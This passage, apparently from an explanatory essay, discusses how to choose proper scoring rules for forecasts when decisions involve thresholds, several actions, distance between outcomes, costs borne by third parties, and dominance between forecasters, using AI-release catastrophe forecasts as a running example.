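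The wording of a question matters too. Levinstein considers someone who would carry an umbrella in heavy rain but not in light rain, and whose decision therefore depends on the chance of heavy rain, not the chance of any rain. Likewise, a developer who would halt an AI system only to prevent severe incidents needs forecasts of severe incidents specifically. Levinstein has no general rule for how finely to divide such events.

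### Choices with more than two actions

For a yes/no event, extra actions only add thresholds, as the flood and sandbags example showed. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that following a forecast in any decision with finitely many actions corresponds to a proper score.

Choosing a score is harder when there are more than two outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a forecaster can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still cause high regret for someone whose choice depends on several of them. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) proposes a score for one such choice, the order in which to search several places. Suppose an engineer is looking for a fault. One part has a 30% chance of being the cause and costs $100 to check, and another has a 20% chance and costs $50. The first is 1.5 times as likely to be the cause but twice as expensive to check, so the engineer should start with the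 second. The score compares ratios of probabilities with ratios of costs, and weights each cost ratio according to how often it occurs.

Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. In Douven's example, two people forecast the grade of a student who then gets a C. David gave grades A, B and C probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%, and Emma gave them 50%, 10% and 40%. Both forecasters get the same Brier score and the same log score, although David gave more probability to B, the grade next to C. Douven proves that one natural correction, giving more weight to answers further from the truth, makes the Brier score improper. He concludes that the right score depends on its purpose.

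But the proof does not cover every score that takes distance into account. The ranked probability score adds up Brier scores for "A" and for "A or B", so it is still proper. It gives David a loss of 0.37 and Emma a loss of 0.61.

### People affected by someone else's decision

Asking only users for their thresholds leaves out the other people their decisions affect. Suppose the AI developer would bear only $10 billion of the catastrophe's trillion-dollar cost. The developer's own threshold for halting would then be 1% instead of 1 in 10,000. A score with all its weight at 1% gives E and F the same result, because the developer would release the system on either forecast.

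A regulator could use a score that reflects the public's losses, and E would then score better. This could help identify the better forecaster, but it would not change the release decision, because E's forecast is still below the developer's threshold. Only a change in who bears the losses or who makes the decision would lead to a halt.

### When the judgement is unnecessary

If one forecaster dominates another, people with different values can agree on which is better. Levinstein gives the example of two sound election polls, one of 5,000 people and one of 50. Anyone who can see only one should choose the larger, whatever decisions they face.

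E dominates F on the catastrophe question in the same way, because E gives the true probability. An evaluator who doesn't know the true probability has to rely on the record, which may show the opposite. In a test of 100 independent questions like this one, there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens. If none happens, F will have the better average under every strictly proper score, and so will dominate E in the sample.
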